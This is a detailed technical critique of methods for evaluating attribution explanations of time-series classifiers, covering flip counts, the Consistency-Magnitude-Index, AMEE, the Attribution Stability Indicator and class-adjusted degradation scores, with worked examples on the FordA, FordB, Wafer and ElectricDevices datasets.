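| Far too high, windows | 1,997 | 1,760 | 1,445 | 1,985 |

In the full table, 61 of the 112 counts lie between 1,743 and 1,746, including all single-point results for every method except occlusion. Six methods that rank the points differently are very unlikely to all be equally good, so the flip count mostly doesn't distinguish them. Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate certain replacement values with one of the classes.

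Where the counts differ, the method with the most flips depends on the strategy. Occlusion ranks first under all six strategies that use zero or a mean, and last under the other ten. For example, it leads with 2,029 flips when zero replaces single points, while saliency leads with 2,088 when a value far below the data replaces windows. Occlusion also replaces values with zero by default in Captum, the library Schlegel and Keim used, and zero is very close to the mean in this dataset. The test therefore probably favours occlusion when it repeats the operation that produced occlusion's scores.

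The 16 strategies also include two duplicates, so only 14 are different. The rows for zero and for the series mean are identical in all three datasets, as expected for standardised series, which have a mean of zero. The two corresponding rows for windows are identical too. The average of a single window is rarely zero, so the software probably used the mean of the whole series there as well.

On FordB, 50 of the 112 flip counts are 1,777 or 1,778 out of 3,636. Overwriting windows with zero raises KernelSHAP's count from 1,777 to 3,472 and saliency's from 1,777 to 3,425, while occlusion's count is only 1,557. But most of these flips happened late, after the test had removed much of the recording. Schlegel and Keim call this pattern unwanted and speculate that the network had learned a range of values for one class and assigned everything else to the other.

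I suspect that the windows give noisy attributions an advantage. If every point above the threshold gets its own window of 50 points, as the 2019 description implies, the amount overwritten depends on how scattered the points are. At the 95th percentile, 25 points are above the threshold. If they are adjacent, their windows cover 74 points, or 15% of the recording. If they are scattered at random, the windows cover more than 90%. An attribution with scattered peaks can therefore flip the prediction just because nearly the whole recording is overwritten. A random ranking would have revealed this, but the 2023 table, unlike the one from 2019, doesn't include one.

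On ElectricDevices, DeepLIFT has the most flips under seven of the 16 strategies, saliency under four, Integrated Gradients under three and KernelSHAP under two. Averaged over all 16, KernelSHAP comes fourth, with 7,709 flips against 7,913 for DeepLIFT. Schlegel and Keim call KernelSHAP the winner. It has the highest count in the table, with 8,906 flips out of 8,926 when the dataset maximum overwrites single points. Choosing a winner by the highest of 112 counts favors a method that happens to suit one replacement value.

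Schlegel and Keim themselves advise using several perturbation strategies and aggregating the results, since the best attribution method changes drastically from one strategy to the next. In their study, the maximum share of series whose prediction flipped was 58% on FordA, 95% on FordB and 99.8% on ElectricDevices. Baer and colleagues summarise the study as showing that no more than 60% of series flipped on most datasets, but that is true only of FordA.

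Schlegel and Keim later combined flips with three other quantities in the Attribution Stability Indicator.

### Measuring consistency as well as size

Two attribution methods can both have a mean degradation score of 0.3 even if one scores 0.3 on every series and the other scores 0.9 on a third of them and 0 on the rest. *Perturbation Effect* (Šimić, Sabol and Veas, 2022) introduced a measure that distinguishes them, the Perturbation Effect Size (PES). PES is the share of series with a positive degradation score minus the share with a negative one, so it is 1 for the first method and 0.33 for the second.

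PES ignores the size of the gap, so a tiny but consistent advantage also scores 1. Šimić, Veas and Sabol therefore combine it with a measure of size, the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS). This weights each gap between the two curves by

((n − i + 1) / n)³

where n is the number of values on each curve and i is the position on it. They divide the weighted sum by its highest possible value, so that the result lies between −1 and 1. For this range to hold, the untouched recording has to count as i = 1. With the five gaps from our example, the weighted score is 0.48, lower than the plain score of 0.64 because the first gap is only 0.33.

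The weights make early differences dominate. Šimić and colleagues overwrote half of each series in 20 steps of 2.5%, and the first five steps carry about two thirds of the total weight. The reasoning is that a good attribution should rank the most important points first, but this weighting penalises attributions for classifiers that must lose several pieces of evidence before their predictions change.

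The Consistency-Magnitude-Index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|)

Here DDS is the average over all series. If DDS and PES have opposite signs, the index is 0. The harmonic mean stays low if either measure is low. With a DDS of 0.30 and a PES of 0.90, the index is 0.45, but with a DDS of 0.02 and the same PES, it is 0.04.

Because the formula drops the signs, −0.30 and −0.90 also give 0.45. An attribution method that consistently ranks the points in reverse order therefore gets the same index as one that ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues accept this because a reversed ranking still separates relevant from irrelevant points. The reversal is harmless only if the user checks the signs before reading the heat map.

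To rank attribution methods, they calculate the index under several replacement strategies and take a weighted average of each method's ranks. Each strategy's weight is the square of the highest index any method achieves with it. In their worked example, the best index is 0.4506 when the series mean overwrites the points and 0.0491 when random noise does, so the first ranking counts about 84 times as much as the second. This keeps useless strategies from distorting the result. However, a strategy can also get extra weight because it suits one particular method, as replacing points with zero seems to suit occlusion.

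Their experiment covered five datasets, 12 rankings (including a random one), 23 replacement strategies and 25 trained networks per dataset. They split each series into fixed windows and ranked the windows by their average score, so they overwrote the same number of points at each step for every method. This removes the advantage that scattered attributions may have had in the flip counts.

The best methods overall were feature ablation, a close relative of occlusion, and GradCAM, which works only on convolutional networks and produces a coarse heat map from their internal activations. Integrated Gradients came next. KernelSHAP and LIME did worst apart from the random ranking, and Šimić and colleagues advise against using them on raw time series. On FordA, the order is almost exactly the reverse of the one that gave Schlegel and Keim their highest flip count:

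| Method | Flips, windows far too low (Schlegel and Keim) | CMI, padding (Šimić and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2,088 | 0.111 |
| KernelSHAP | 2,049 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 1,804 | 0.336 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1,768 | 0.222 |
| Occlusion / feature ablation | 1,639 | 0.451 |

Padding, which fills a window with the last measurement before it, gave the highest index on this dataset. The random ranking scored 0.009 there, so KernelSHAP did no better than chance. The studies used different networks, and one explained training series while the other explained test series, so some disagreement is expected. But when Šimić and colleagues overwrote parts of FordA series with values far outside the data, every method had an index of zero. Schlegel and Keim may therefore have learned very little about the attributions from the strategy that produced the most flips.

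I find the newer ranking more credible because it uses both curves and overwrites equal amounts. Feature ablation shares a replacement value with the test, but that doesn't fully explain its success, since it also came first with padding. I am less confident in the poor results for KernelSHAP and LIME, because Šimić and colleagues ran both with Captum's default settings, which draw only 25 samples per explanation. That is too few for any method to estimate 500 separate scores reliably, so the poor results may be due to the number of samples rather than the methods themselves.

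Studies still disagree. *Signal or noise?*, a recent study of 90 convolutional networks that classify electrocardiograms, measured performance by the AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Overwriting the 30% of the input that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the AUROC to about 0.50. The AUROC fell to about 0.65 for saliency, DeepLIFTSHAP and gradients multiplied by the input, but only to 0.92 for GradCAM. GradCAM therefore ranks last here, although it was one of the two best methods for Šimić and colleagues. Overwriting the top points of a coarse map like GradCAM's removes a few long stretches, while a detailed map can lead to damage in every heartbeat in the recording. A curve for the least relevant points would therefore help to show whether GradCAM really missed what the networks use.

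### Pooling classifiers and strategies

AMEE, a framework published in 2024, ranks explanations with a committee of classifiers. Its candidates include a ResNet, a nearest-neighbour classifier and three others that extract features in different ways, and only those with sufficient accuracy join the committee. The procedure has four steps:

1. Overwrite the top 10%, 20% and so on of the time points, up to the whole series, with each of four strategies. Two use a mean or random noise based on all the data, and two use the mean or noise for that particular time step.
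2. Measure the accuracy of every committee member at each step and calculate the area under its accuracy curve. A smaller area means a more informative explanation.
3. For each pair of classifier and strategy, rescale the areas so that the best explanation gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
4. Average the rescaled areas, stretch the averages to run from 0 to 1 again and subtract them from 1. The result is the "explanation power".

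Pooling makes it less likely that a quirk of one classifier or one replacement value determines the ranking. However, rescaling discards the size of the differences between explanations, so areas of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become 0, 0.5 and 1, just as areas of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 do. The best explanation always gets a power of 1, even if all of them are poor. The comparison therefore needs to include a random explanation, which beat established methods on some real datasets.

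AMEE also changes what the test measures. If our engine classifier relies on a faint hum at the start of the recording, but the committee relies on the knock in the middle, an attribution that correctly highlights the hum will score lower than one that wrongly highlights the knock. AMEE suits a user who wants to find the parts of a series that distinguish the classes, but someone who needs to know why a particular classifier called an engine abnormal has to run the test on that classifier.

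## The Attribution Stability Indicator

Flip counts and degradation scores measure how the classifier's output responds when a tester overwrites highly ranked time points. They don't measure how much of the series the tester had to alter or whether the explanation changes along with the prediction. Schlegel and Keim began to record both in their study of 16 replacement strategies. They calculated the Euclidean and cosine distances between each series and its altered version, and between the attributions for the two, and said they wanted to combine such distances with flips in a single measure.

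The Attribution Stability Indicator (ASI) was published in October 2023. To calculate it, the tester overwrites the top-ranked points of a series, computes a second attribution for the altered series and combines four quantities into one score, with lower scores being better.

### Five requirements and a formula

Schlegel and Keim derive ASI from five requirements:

1. Overwriting the top-ranked points should change the predicted class.
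2. It should change the class probabilities drastically.
3. The attribution of the altered series should differ considerably from the original attribution, because the prediction has changed.
4. The altered series should stay close to the original.
5. Users should be able to weight the other four requirements to suit their task.

The requirement about probabilities gives partial credit to attributions that weaken a prediction without flipping it. The one about attributions is based on a plot of the attributions for all FordA training series. Schlegel and Keim used UMAP, a projection method, to draw each list of 500 scores as a dot on a plane, with similar lists close together. Ideally the two classes form two clusters, and overwriting the right points moves a series from its own cluster towards the other. The series must also stay close to the original because every overwritten stretch adds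 jumps to the curve, and the jumps alone can change the prediction.

With x and a for the original series and attribution, and x′ and a′ for the altered series and its attribution, the formula is:

ASI = ¼ × [w₁F + w₂(1 − J) + w₃R(a, a′) + w₄(1 − R(x, x′))]

| Term | Meaning | Reaches 0, its best value, when |
|---|---|---|
| Flip: F | 0 if the predicted class changes, otherwise 1 | the class changes |
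| Probability: 1 − J | J is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class probabilities before and after | the probabilities are as different as possible |
| Attribution: R(a, a′) | the Pearson correlation ρ of the attributions, rescaled as R = (ρ + 1)/2 | the attributions have a correlation of −1 |
| Series: 1 − R(x, x′) | one minus the rescaled correlation of the two series | the series have a correlation of 1 |

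If all four weights are 1, the score lies between 0 and 1. Weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) reduce ASI to a flip count, since the average score is a quarter of the share of series that didn't flip. For instance, saliency produced 2,088 flips on FordA's 3,601 training series, which would give an average score of 0.105.

### The Jensen–Shannon distance

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by way of their average M:

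J = √(½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)), where D(P‖M) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Comparing P and Q directly would give a value that depends on their order and can be infinite. Comparing each of them with their average avoids both problems.

Suppose overwriting the top-ranked points of the engine recording cuts the probability of "abnormal" from 0.93 to 0.28. Then P = (0.93, 0.07), Q = (0.28, 0.72) and M = (0.605, 0.395). The divergences of P and Q from M are 0.40 and 0.31, their average is 0.36, and the distance is the square root of that average, 0.60.

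The flip term is coarse, and the distance makes up for this by measuring how much the probability changes. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip but gives a distance of only 0.02, while a fall from 0.93 to 0.51 doesn't count as a flip but gives a distance of 0.42.

However, the largest possible distance depends on the classifier's initial confidence. If the probability of "abnormal" falls from 0.93 to 0, the distance is 0.90. If it falls from 0.60 to 0, the distance is only 0.63, so even a perfect attribution gets a probability term of 0.37. A classifier that makes many uncertain predictions therefore tends to get worse ASI scores, whichever attribution method the tester uses.

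Schlegel and Keim state that the Jensen-Shannon distance ranges from 0 to 1, but this is true only with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the maximum is √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so the probability term can't fall below about 0.17. SciPy's *jensenshannon*, a common implementation, takes the base as an optional argument, so testers should set it to 2.

They chose this distance over the similar Hellinger distance because, in a preliminary experiment, it put more emphasis on the tails of the distributions. That reason doesn't apply to FordA or FordB, where each distribution consists of only two probabilities and so has no tails.

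### How the weights pick the winner

Consider three attribution methods, A, B and C, tested on the same engine recording:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | flips | stays the same | flips |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Correlation of the attributions | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Correlation of the series | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0 |

Method A flips the prediction while leaving most of the recording intact. Method C affects the classifier more, but the altered recording no longer resembles the original. Method B barely alters the recording, but it lowers the probability of "abnormal" only from 0.93 to about 0.65.

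With equal weights, the scores for A and C are:

ASI(A) = ¼ × (0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.05) = 0.2125

ASI(C) = ¼ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.2000

C wins narrowly, scoring 0.2377 to A's 0.2376 with natural logarithms. The ranking depends on the base of the logarithm, and raising the weight of the series term from 1 to 1.12 would also put A ahead.

Schlegel and Keim don't use equal weights in their experiments. Their main choice is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 3), and they also try (0.5, 1, 1, 2) on ElectricDevices. The last row of this table swaps the weights of the attribution and series terms in their main choice:

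| Weights (flip, probability, attribution, series) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2125 | 0.6525 | **0.2000** |
| 0.5, 1, 0.5, 3 | **0.1875** | 0.4200 | 0.4250 |
| 0.5, 1, 1, 2 | **0.2250** | 0.5300 | 0.3250 |
| 0.5, 1, 3, 0.5 | 0.4063 | 0.9763 | **0.2375** |

With the paper's main weights, A beats C by a wide margin. B also beats C, but only very slightly, even though B never flips the prediction. A class change was the first requirement, but here it counts for only a tenth of the total weight.

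Schlegel and Keim describe their weights as a way to get a high distance between the attributions before and after overwriting. However, their formula gives the series term a weight of 3 and the attribution term a weight of 0.5. If they ran the formula as written, 60% of the weight went to keeping the series similar and 10% to their stated purpose. If they meant the 3 for the attributions, as in the swapped row, the ranking of A and C reverses.

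The paper also describes the weights as numbers between zero and one, which rules out a weight of 3. The weights in its main experiment add up to 5, so the highest possible score is 1.25, not 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 4 would keep every score between 0 and 1, so scores under different weights would share a scale. It wouldn't settle which weights to use, since the ranking of A and C in each row would stay the same.

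### A changed attribution earns a better score

ASI's attribution term improves when the attributions before and after overwriting disagree, although the same disagreement is a fault in a small-perturbation test. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between the two attributions is an excellent result in a small-perturbation test, but it gives an ASI attribution term of 0.995, almost the worst possible value.

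These aims are compatible in principle. An ideal attribution would stay stable under slight noise and change when the predicted class changes, but ASI tests only for the change. The formula also applies the attribution term whether or not the class flips. If the correlation of method B's attributions were −0.6 instead of 0.8, with everything else unchanged, its score with equal weights would improve from 0.6525 to 0.4775, although the predicted class is the same before and after. Schlegel and Keim justify requiring attributions to change by the change in the prediction, so the term should count only for series whose predicted class flips.

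The name therefore doesn't fit, and "responsiveness" would describe the attribution term better. In their earlier paper, Schlegel and Keim planned to include the local Lipschitz estimate in a future measure to rank consistent attributions higher. ASI doesn't include this estimate, so a user who wants to measure stability must also run a small-perturbation test.

Unlike sensitivity, ASI's attribution term penalizes a procedure that returns the same uneven list of scores for every recording. Such a procedure would be perfectly stable, but its attributions before and after overwriting would have a correlation of 1, which gives the term its worst value.

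Randomness, however, improves the score. A procedure that drew 500 new random numbers for every recording would have a correlation of about 0 and an attribution term of 0.5, better than B's 0.9. Methods that depend on random sampling also benefit, but less. If half the variance in each attribution is independent sampling noise, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, and the attribution term improves from 0.9 to 0.7. This may have helped GradientSHAP, which draws random samples and did well in two of the comparisons below.

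The formula also leaves open which class the second attribution should explain. After a flip from abnormal to normal, the tester can ask what still speaks for "abnormal" in the altered recording or what speaks for "normal". A linear classifier with ten time points shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose its score for "abnormal" is

f(x) = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃ + … + x₁₀ − 10

and its score for "normal" is −f(x). If all ten measurements equal 1, f(x) is 8 and the prediction is "abnormal". Saliency (with signs) and Integrated Gradients (with a zero baseline) both return the scores (5, 5, 1, …, 1). Overwriting the two top-ranked points with zero lowers f to −2, and the class flips. The correlations between the original and new attributions are:

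| Class that the second attribution explains | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, as before | 1 | −1 |
| Normal, the new prediction | −1 | 1 |

The gradient of f is the same everywhere, so the saliency scores change only if the tester switches to the other class, which reverses their signs. Integrated Gradients gives the two overwritten points a score of zero because they now equal the baseline. Its new scores for "abnormal" are (0, 0, 1, …, 1), the reverse of the original pattern.

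All of these attributions describe the classifier correctly, but in the top row Integrated Gradients gets the best possible attribution term and saliency gets the worst. In the bottom row, the results are reversed. If the tester ignores the signs of the saliency scores, as many implementations do, saliency gets the worst value in both rows. Real networks are not linear, so the effect will rarely be this extreme. However, a study that reports ASI needs to state which class the second attribution explains and whether the scores are signed.

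### What the series term can detect

Replacing points in a standardised series with zero can't make the series correlation negative, so the series term stays below 0.5 and uses only half of its nominal range. If the remaining points still average about zero, the correlation is roughly the square root of their share of the original series' sum of squared values. Method A's correlation of 0.9 would then mean that the remaining points account for about 81% of that sum.

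When the tester overwrites windows, scattered attributions may have an advantage in flip counts, which the series correlation term helps to offset. Suppose the tester replaces 15% of the signal with zeros for a compact attribution and 90% for a scattered one. The series correlations are then about 0.92 and 0.32. With the paper's main weights, the term adds 0.03 to the compact attribution's score and 0.26 to the scattered one's.

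The correlation responds just as strongly to the replacement value. Overwriting 50 typical points out of 500 with zero leaves a series correlation of about 0.95. Using −10 instead, which is far below anything in the data, reduces it to 0.29, and using −100 reduces it to 0.03. Method C's correlation of 0 could therefore come from a recording in which 450 of the 500 points are unchanged. ASI scores obtained with different replacement values aren't comparable.

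The Attribution Stability Indicator (ASI) also depends on how many points the tester overwrites. The tester sets a threshold, such as the 90th percentile of the attribution scores, and ASI is calculated at that threshold rather than over a range of increasing amounts. A lower threshold overwrites more points, which usually makes the prediction more likely to flip and the perturbed series less similar to the original. Reporting ASI at several thresholds would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on this choice.

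An altered series can also be unrealistic despite correlating highly with the original. A recording with a block of 50 zeros still correlates at 0.95, but an engine wouldn't produce a perfectly flat stretch in the middle of a noisy signal, so the classifier's output on such a recording may mean little. Schlegel and Keim acknowledge that ASI lacks a check for out-of-distribution inputs and propose adding one.

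### Experiments on three datasets

Schlegel and Keim calculated ASI for a small convolutional network and a ResNet, both trained for 500 epochs without early stopping. The accuracies on the training and test series show heavy overfitting in several cases:

| Dataset | Convolutional network (training / test) | ResNet (training / test) |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| FordB | 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
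| ElectricDevices | 0.97 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.74 |

The comparison covers saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFTSHAP. It omits Occlusion and KernelSHAP because they were too slow or needed further tuning, although the same researchers had called KernelSHAP the best method a few months earlier. It also has no random attribution as a control.

For each dataset, the researchers used the replacement strategy that had produced the most flips in their earlier study: windows of far-too-low values for FordA, windows of zeros for FordB and the dataset maximum for ElectricDevices. But they had since added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, to the convolutional network, and now saw fewer flips. They concede that other strategies might suit the new network better. The FordA set-up is unclear, because the paper's example of a single FordA test series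 describes replacing each relevant point and two neighbours on either side with zeros, not far-too-low values.

GradientSHAP had the lowest ASI on this series by a small margin. GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients had the lowest correlations between attributions, while saliency altered the series least. One series can illustrate the calculation, but it is weak evidence about which method is better.

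For whole datasets, Schlegel and Keim plotted the distribution of ASI scores for each attribution method beside the number of flips and a UMAP projection of the attributions. They first checked whether ASI varied more between methods than the flip count did. On the FordA training data, the flip counts hardly differed but the ASI distributions did. They found the same on the other datasets and took this to confirm their hypothesis. This is weak support, because adding three continuous quantities to a yes-or-no answer makes almost any score more varied, and adding random numbers would have the same effect.

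Schlegel and Keim claim, more ambitiously, that the ASI distribution indicates how useful the projection is. For the convolutional network on FordA, they report that the closer the distribution looked to a Gaussian, the better the projection separated the two classes. DeepLIFT and DeepLIFTSHAP separated them well. Where the classes mixed, the classifier was mostly uncertain, and they suggest inspecting such series for wrong labels or signs of overfitting. This is a sensible use of a projection, but it doesn't require ASI.

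They judged both the bell shape and the separation by eye, and report no statistical test of normality or numerical measure of how well the clusters separate. It is also hard to see why a good attribution method should produce a bell curve. A method that met every requirement perfectly on every series would score 0 each time, so its distribution would be a single spike. The correlations between unrelated random attributions, by contrast, form a bell curve around zero.

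Several of the results also conflict with a simple reading of the score:

- On FordB with the convolutional network, saliency had the lowest ASI, but it was the exception to the pattern linking bell curves to well-separated classes.
- On FordB with the ResNet, the SHAP methods had higher scores than the purely gradient-based ones, yet their projections separated the classes and those of the gradient-based methods didn't.
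- On ElectricDevices, GradientSHAP had the lowest score, but its projection didn't separate the seven classes. After Schlegel and Keim changed the weights to (0.5, 1, 1, 2), DeepLIFTSHAP had the lowest score and its projection showed clusters for different classes.

The ElectricDevices result is circular as evidence for ASI. If a tester adjusts the weights until a method with an attractive projection gets the lowest score, the agreement between score and projection shows only that the adjustment worked. Testing the weights would require choosing them on some datasets and checking them on others.

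Well-separated clusters aren't a reliable sign of a faithful attribution either. If a network decides between two classes by measuring the height of the same peak, a correct attribution without signs will highlight that peak in both classes, and the projection should mix them. Schlegel and Keim coloured the dots by true class, but an attribution explains the predicted class. The convolutional network misclassifies 28% of FordB's test series, so even attributions that separated the predicted classes perfectly would look mixed. Schlegel and Keim also recommend trying other projections, such as principal component analysis, because UMAP can settle on a poor solution.

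For FordA, both networks' predictions flipped only from class 1 to class −1. Schlegel and Keim conclude that the networks had learned features of one class and assigned everything else to the other. The networks may also associate the replacement value with one of the classes, a problem that Baer and colleagues studied in 2025. In either case, one-way flips distort ASI because every series in the class that never flips gets at least 0.125 from the flip term under the main weights, and probably a worse probability term too. This can split the distribution of ASI into two peaks, one for each class, even if the attributions are equally good for both.

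### Comparison with infidelity

Schlegel and Keim also compared ASI with the infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues, using the convolutional network on FordA. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the output change predicted from the attribution scores and the actual change, so lower is better here too.

Unlike ASI, infidelity doesn't involve a second attribution. In the example with ten time points, setting x₁ and x₂ to zero changes each by 1, so the original scores predict a fall of 5 + 5 = 10. The output does fall by 10, from 8 to −2, so infidelity is 0 for both saliency and Integrated Gradients, while their ASI attribution terms lie at opposite ends of the scale.

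Infidelity also depends on an arbitrary choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove that different choices make different attribution methods optimal. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes at single points, and occlusion is optimal when single points are replaced with zero. For one particular distribution over subsets of points, the optimum corresponds to Shapley values. A report of infidelity that doesn't describe the perturbations therefore omits much of the result.

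Saliency and Integrated Gradients had the best infidelity on the FordA training series, as did DeepLIFTSHAP and Integrated Gradients on the test series. Schlegel and Keim contrast these results with their own assessment that Integrated Gradients was less suitable and its projections were flawed.

Integrated Gradients is the only method that did well on both sets of series, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer ASI's result. Infidelity at least compares the scores with the classifier's behavior, whereas the case against Integrated Gradients rests largely on how the projections look. The infidelity ranking also needs care, because saliency scores are rates of change, while Integrated Gradients scores already include the distance from the baseline. Yeh and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only within each kind, or converting one kind into the other first. The ASI paper doesn't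 mention such a conversion, or which perturbations the comparison used.

### Later versions and use

Springer published the ASI paper in 2025, in the revised proceedings of workshops held at a machine learning conference in Turin in September 2023. Schlegel and Keim kept the abstract and all 35 references from the 2023 version, which suggests that they didn't extend the measure. There seems to be no independent study that uses ASI to rank attribution methods, and no published comparison that shows which weights to use. Schlegel and Keim had proposed a larger benchmark to determine the weights, with TimeREISE among the methods tested.

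The safest way to use ASI now is to report its four quantities separately: the share of series that flip in each direction, the Jensen–Shannon distance, the correlation of the attributions and the correlation of the series. Readers can then see that method C had the stronger effect on the classifier and method A preserved the recording, which they can't tell from the difference between 0.2125 and 0.2000. The correlation of the attributions is easier to interpret if the tester calculates it only for series that flipped and compares it with the correlation between repeated runs on the unaltered series.

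## How the choice of replacement value biases the result

Suppose a classifier calls a recording abnormal if any of its 500 measurements exceeds 2, and normal otherwise. Overwriting measurements with zero can flip an abnormal recording, because it can remove every value above 2. It can never flip a normal recording, however good the attribution, because zero doesn't exceed 2. Overwriting with 3 has the opposite effect:

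| Original prediction | Overwriting with 0 | Overwriting with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | flips once every value above 2 is gone | never flips |
| Normal | never flips | flips at the first point, whichever it is |

The ranking of the time points affects the result only when zeros replace points in an abnormal recording. In the other three cases, a perfect attribution and a random one get the same result, so the test measures only the classifier.

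Real networks are more complicated, but something similar happens whenever a tester overwrites points with a constant. If zeros replace every measurement, all the series become the same flat line, so the classifier must put them in the same class. With two classes, the final prediction then differs from the original for every series first assigned to one class and for none assigned to the other. Most tests stop before that point, but each replacement brings the series closer to the flat line. Running the classifier on a flat line at the replacement value shows which class that value favours.

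### Why about half of the FordA series flip

The flip counts that Schlegel and Keim reported in July 2023 fit this pattern. On FordA, more than half of the counts were between 1,743 and 1,746 out of 3,601 series, or about 48%. According to Baer and colleagues, 48.7% of the FordA training series, or about 1,754, belong to class 1. On FordB, the most common counts, 1,777 and 1,778, were just as close to the size of class 1, which contains about 1,774 series. The networks misclassified about 1% of the training series, which is enough to explain the small differences.

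The most likely explanation is that nearly every series in class 1 flipped and hardly any in class −1 did. This is an inference from the totals, but Schlegel and Keim's own study of the Attribution Stability Indicator supports it. In that study, FordA predictions flipped only from class 1 to class −1, both for a ResNet and for a slightly modified version of the earlier network.

The FordA network probably doesn't use a simple threshold, though. If it did, high and low replacement values would flip different classes, and some counts would be near 1,858, the number of remaining series. Instead, zeros, the dataset maximum and far-too-low values all produced 1,743 flips for most methods. Schlegel and Keim's explanation fits better: if the network detects a pattern typical of class 1 and assigns everything else to class −1, any severe damage has the same effect. A count of 1,743 would then mean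 only that the test eventually destroyed the pattern, which would happen with almost any ranking once the test had overwritten three quarters of the points.

Reporting flips by class would expose the problem. Schlegel and Keim propose publishing results with a "perturbation analysis card", which includes the total number of flips and a chart of the classes before and after each flip.

### Class-dependent effects on four datasets

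In February 2025, Baer and colleagues measured how much the results of perturbation analysis differ between classes. They used ResNet and InceptionTime networks on FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices, with 300 test series from each class. For each series, they explained the predicted class with saliency, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion. They then overwrote 2% of the points at a time until they had replaced half, once starting with the highest-ranked points and once with the lowest-ranked, and calculated the degradation score.

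They compared six replacement strategies:

| Strategy | What replaces each measurement |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | a random value from a normal distribution with the series' own mean and standard deviation |
| Uniform noise | a random value between the series' minimum and maximum |
| Opposite | the same value with its sign reversed |
| Inverse | the series maximum minus the measurement |
| Local mean | the average over a window a tenth of the series long, ending at that point |
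| Zero | 0 |

They also tested a grid of constants from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

Zero and the local mean often gave the highest average degradation scores. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP tended to do best, while saliency often scored around zero or below. But the replacement value could overturn the ranking, as these average scores for InceptionTime on Wafer show:

| Replacement | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GradientSHAP | Occlusion |
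|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.016 | −0.098 | 0.119 | 0.177 | −0.204 |

The two methods that perform best when replacing points with zeros are the two worst when replacing them with Gaussian noise, even though the network and the attribution methods were the same in both rows. Using only zeros, a researcher would recommend occlusion, but using only Gaussian noise, they would conclude that it ranks the points in reverse order of importance.

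A second problem was that the scores differed by class. For InceptionTime on FordB with the local mean, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion had clearly positive scores in class 1, but their scores in class 0 clustered tightly around zero. (Baer and colleagues renumbered the classes, so their class 0 is the original class −1.) Saliency and SmoothGrad had mostly negative scores in class 1 and scores near zero in class 0. The test therefore separated good rankings from bad ones in class 1 but almost not at all in class 0. With occlusion, class 0 barely responded to any of the six strategies.

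The strategies with the highest averages often had the largest differences between classes, which may be because one class responded very strongly and raised the average. Choosing a replacement value by its average score, as a tester naturally would, therefore tends to pick one that works for only part of the data.

### The class-adjusted degradation score

To account for these differences, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

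DS_c = mean DS − α × Δ

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and they use 1. For two classes with average scores DS₀ and DS₁, the penalty is half the difference between them:

Δ = ½ × |DS₁ − DS₀|

In the paper's worked example, one class scores 1 and the other 0. If the classes are equally large, the mean is 0.5, which looks moderately good. The penalty is also 0.5, so the class-adjusted score is 0.

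The threshold classifier produces this case. Suppose every abnormal recording has one value above 2 and the attribution ranks it first. Overwriting that value with zero flips the prediction, while overwriting the lowest-ranked half of the points changes nothing, so the abnormal class scores 1. The normal class scores 0 whatever the ranking. The class-adjusted score is therefore 0, even though no attribution could do better. Because a low DS_c can mean that the replacement value doesn't suit one of the classes, it shouldn't count against the attribution method until the tester has ruled this out.

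With two equally large classes and α = 1, the formula simplifies. The mean minus half the difference is just the lower of the two class scores. Since Baer and colleagues sampled 300 series per class, their published results also let us work out the higher one. These are the values for InceptionTime with zeros:

| Dataset and method | Mean DS | Lower class score (DS_c) | Higher class score |
|---|---|---|---|
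| FordA, saliency | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |
| FordA, Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| FordA, occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, saliency | −0.072 | −0.159 | 0.015 |
| FordB, occlusion | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer, occlusion | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

On FordA, occlusion succeeds and saliency fails in only one of the two classes. In the other class, the three methods' results are indistinguishable.

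Class sizes can then determine the overall score. About 89% of Wafer's test series belong to one class. Averaged over the whole test set instead of a balanced sample, occlusion's score would be about 0.48 if the larger class were the responsive one, but only 0.07 if the smaller class were.

When classes differ in size, DS_c can also fall outside the range of −1 to 1 that Baer and colleagues state. Suppose 90% of the series belong to one class and score −1, while the rest belong to the other and score 1. The mean is −0.8, and subtracting the penalty of 1 gives −1.8. Their balanced samples avoid this, as would averaging the class scores instead of the individual series scores.

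For datasets with more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs of classes, which is much more lenient. If one of seven equally large classes scored 0 and the other six scored 0.4, the mean would be 0.34 and DS_c would still be 0.29. Baer and colleagues warn that the pairwise average may understate class effects on ElectricDevices, the only dataset they used with more than two classes. Listing the seven class scores separately would show which class was unresponsive.

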